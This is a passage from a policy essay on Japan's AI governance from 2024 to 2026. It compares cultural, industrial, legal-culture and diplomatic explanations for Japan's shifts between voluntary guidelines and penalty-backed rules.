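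Germany's population is nearly as old as Japan's, and it has about the same number of robots per worker and a similar worry about being behind in AI. Its AI law is strict because the EU made it, so the law was not Germany's free choice. The German government's own position was closer to Japan's. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the law, Germany joined France and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models underlying generative AI. It had AI start-ups to protect. This is some of the best evidence for the industrial explanation, since three governments without Japan's robot stories responded to the same weakness in AI in the same way.

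Five countries are too few to measure how much each cause matters, and choosing other countries would have given a different picture. But one clear exception is enough to show that a condition does not always lead to soft law, or that a country can choose soft law without it. On this evidence, the form of a country's AI law does not follow from the age of its population, its use of robots or its stories about them.

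### From 2024 to 2026

A factor that stayed the same cannot by itself explain why Japan's policy changed direction three times in under three years, moving towards binding rules in 2024, away from them in 2025 and back again in 2026.

| | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Officials and the ruling party consider binding rules for large models | A bill without penalties | An outline with penalties |
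| Robot stories | Familiar | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Labour shortage | Severe | Severe | Severe |
| Place in AI | Behind | Behind | Further behind |
| Rules abroad | EU and United States adding duties | American order repealed, Europe worried about overregulation | EU and California impose duties |
| Diet | Government majority | Government in a minority | Large majority in the lower house |
| Evidence of danger | Mostly forecasts | Mostly forecasts | More capable models, rising cyberattacks and an inquiry that some firms ignored |

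No published poll has asked people in Japan the same question about AI at all three dates, so small changes in opinion remain possible. But for robot culture to explain the 2026 proposal, people in Japan would have had to become much less comfortable with machines in about 18 months, and there is no sign that they did.

One defence of the cultural explanation is that culture sets how much danger a country will accept before it legislates. On this view, friendly stories about robots raised Japan's threshold, and the new models of 2026 crossed it. This is consistent with Japan's move towards binding rules, but Japan's threshold does not look unusually high. China, the EU, South Korea and California adopted binding rules before Japan's government proposed them, while Britain and Singapore had not done so by the start of 2026. The argument is also circular unless someone measures the threshold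 independently of when countries legislate.

The industrial explanation predicts the wrong change in policy. By 2025 Japan had fallen further behind in AI use and investment, which should have made its government more reluctant to add penalties. The government proposed them anyway, while continuing to remove other legal obstacles to AI. Industrial goals evidently explain why it promotes AI, but something else determines whether it penalizes companies that ignore the state.

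The legal-culture explanation fits better than it first appears to. Its best advocate, Yoshinaga, wrote in November 2025 that the model rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government might need stronger measures if these failed. A year later the working group gave companies' failure to cooperate as one of its reasons for penalties. On this reading, Japan relied on soft law because officials believed it worked, and they changed their minds when it partly failed.

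Foreign rules moved in the direction the diplomatic explanation predicts at all three dates. The ruling party's advisers opened their February 2024 draft with a survey of new rules in Europe, the United States and China, and in 2026 the working group cited the EU and California. But the Diet's balance changed at the same times, so the timing does not distinguish foreign influence from domestic politics. AI models were more capable in 2025 than in 2024, so if capability alone drove policy, Japan would have moved further towards binding rules in 2025 instead of retreating.

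In 2026, officials had a new danger to point to. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the outline came as cyberattacks using AI were rising. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister responsible, told the working group's first meeting that a simple choice between tightening and loosening regulation no longer fitted the problem. None of the four explanations includes the technology itself, which seems to have mattered more than any of them in 2026.

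### What officials wrote

The Cabinet Office gives Japan's lag in AI and public unease about the risks as its two reasons for the AI Promotion Act. Its slides of November 2025 repeat them and add the aim of making the law a model for the world. In an internal explanation of the bill, officials listed the principles behind it as research capacity and competitiveness, coordination from research to use, transparency, and a leading role in international cooperation. Apart from public unease, these reasons are industrial and diplomatic. If culture guided officials, one might expect some of their reasons to concern friendly robots or spirits in machines, but none does.

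Official silence about robot culture is weak evidence on its own. Officials drafting a bill have to show the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that the country needs it, and a national fondness for robots would not help them do that. People also seldom write down assumptions that everyone around them shares.

But officials were willing to write about national character when it helped their case. The expert group described Japanese companies as careful to obey the law. In slides for a September 2025 lecture on AI, Shoji Watanabe listed Japanese caution among the causes of the country's lag in developing AI, along with too little investment, too few specialists and a shortage of training data. Watanabe noted that the slides included personal views. Both descriptions portray the Japanese as cautious, which is nearly the opposite of the robot-culture explanation.

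The public unease in the Cabinet Office's list is stronger evidence than the absence of robots. If officials had believed the public was comfortable with AI, they would have had no reason to cite public anxiety to justify a law. The government did use friendly robots in its publicity, as with the Inobe family in 2007, but it did not mention them when it explained its laws.

### Japan without Astro Boy

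Suppose Japan had the same population, factories, ministries and allies, but neither Tezuka nor anyone else had drawn friendly robots. Which of the four features of Japan's position on governing AI would be different?

Without Japan's robot culture, the government would still promote AI, because the shortage of workers and the digital deficit would be the same. Physical AI would still appeal to a country with strong robot makers and a lot of factory data. The government's priorities might differ slightly, since a robot that people feel comfortable living with would be a less obvious long-term research goal, and more of the money might go to robots that look like machines.

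Without its robot culture, Japan would probably have had equally light domestic rules. In 2021 and 2024, officials cited how quickly the technology was changing, the risk to innovation and the existence of other laws, and none of these reasons depends on that culture. The rules might even have been lighter, because some of the most determined supporters of regulation came from Japan's comics and animation industries. Many of the people who asked for penalties in the 2025 consultation were worried about copyright and fake images.

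Japan would still have led the Hiroshima process, since it held the G7 presidency in 2023 and had been working on AI principles since 2016.

Japan's view of AI safety is the part of its approach most likely to have differed under a different robot culture. If Japanese officials had grown up only with films like *The Terminator*, they might have given loss of control more than a sentence in 2024. Even this is uncertain, because *Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989, already featured a program that escapes its makers, and the habits of focusing on product quality and reassuring the public would have pushed officials towards the same narrow view.

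A weakness of the experiment is that it holds constant an industry the stories may have helped to create. Some engineers went into robotics because of Astro Boy. But Kawasaki's first robot owed more to an American licence and a labour shortage, and South Korea and Singapore now have more robots per worker than Japan.

Japan in the early 1980s comes close to the reverse case, with the stories but without the shortage of young people or the weak industry. The population was young, the country led the world in robots, and the first readers of Astro Boy were adults. Yet the labour ministry brought in its binding safety rules for factory robots at that time, despite the stories and the wish to sell robots.

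### What culture may still explain

Defenders of the cultural explanation can accept all this and make the smaller claim that culture influences the tone of policy, the aims of research and the problems officials notice, while other causes explain the choice between guidelines and statutes. Habuka's version is already close to this, since he uses robot culture to explain enthusiasm for adoption.

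The claim about tone is partly right. Yoshinaga finds *wa*, or harmony, in Japan's patient approach to the Hiroshima process, and Japanese officials do present policy as cooperation more readily than their European colleagues. But every G7 text needs the agreement of all seven governments, and Italy and Canada also produced agreed texts when they held the chair. So harmony may describe how Japanese officials like to work without explaining what they achieved.

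The evidence about research aims is better because it comes from what the government funds. The household robot in the Moonshot programme looks much like the robot companions in comics, and Pepper and Aibo show the same taste for sociable machines. A country with Japan's population but different stories about robots might have spent the money on lifting equipment instead.

Culture probably also affects what officials think is worth protecting. In October 2025, after OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had produced clips with characters resembling those in Japanese animation, the Japanese government asked the company not to infringe copyright. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures. Here popular culture led the government to press an AI company, the opposite of what the robot-culture explanation predicts.

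Emotion recognition is a more promising case for the cultural explanation. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Japan has no such ban, and Japanese companies have for years sold emotion-reading robots as friendly products. Familiarity with these robots may have made emotion recognition look harmless. But most other countries have no ban either, and in 2026 the Japanese cabinet listed emotional dependence on AI among the risks it was watching.

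Legal culture is a stronger explanation of this limited kind. The 2026 outline is hard law, but it begins with guidance and threatens a fine only if the company refuses to comply, whereas a European regulator can fine a company for the original fault. Japanese officials had decided that guidance was no longer enough, yet they still wrote the law this way, as a ministry used to administrative guidance naturally would. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group kept to indirect penalties even for the power to collect information quickly, a power it called indispensable. The habit is not unique to Japan, since South Korea's science ministry also issues orders to correct violations.
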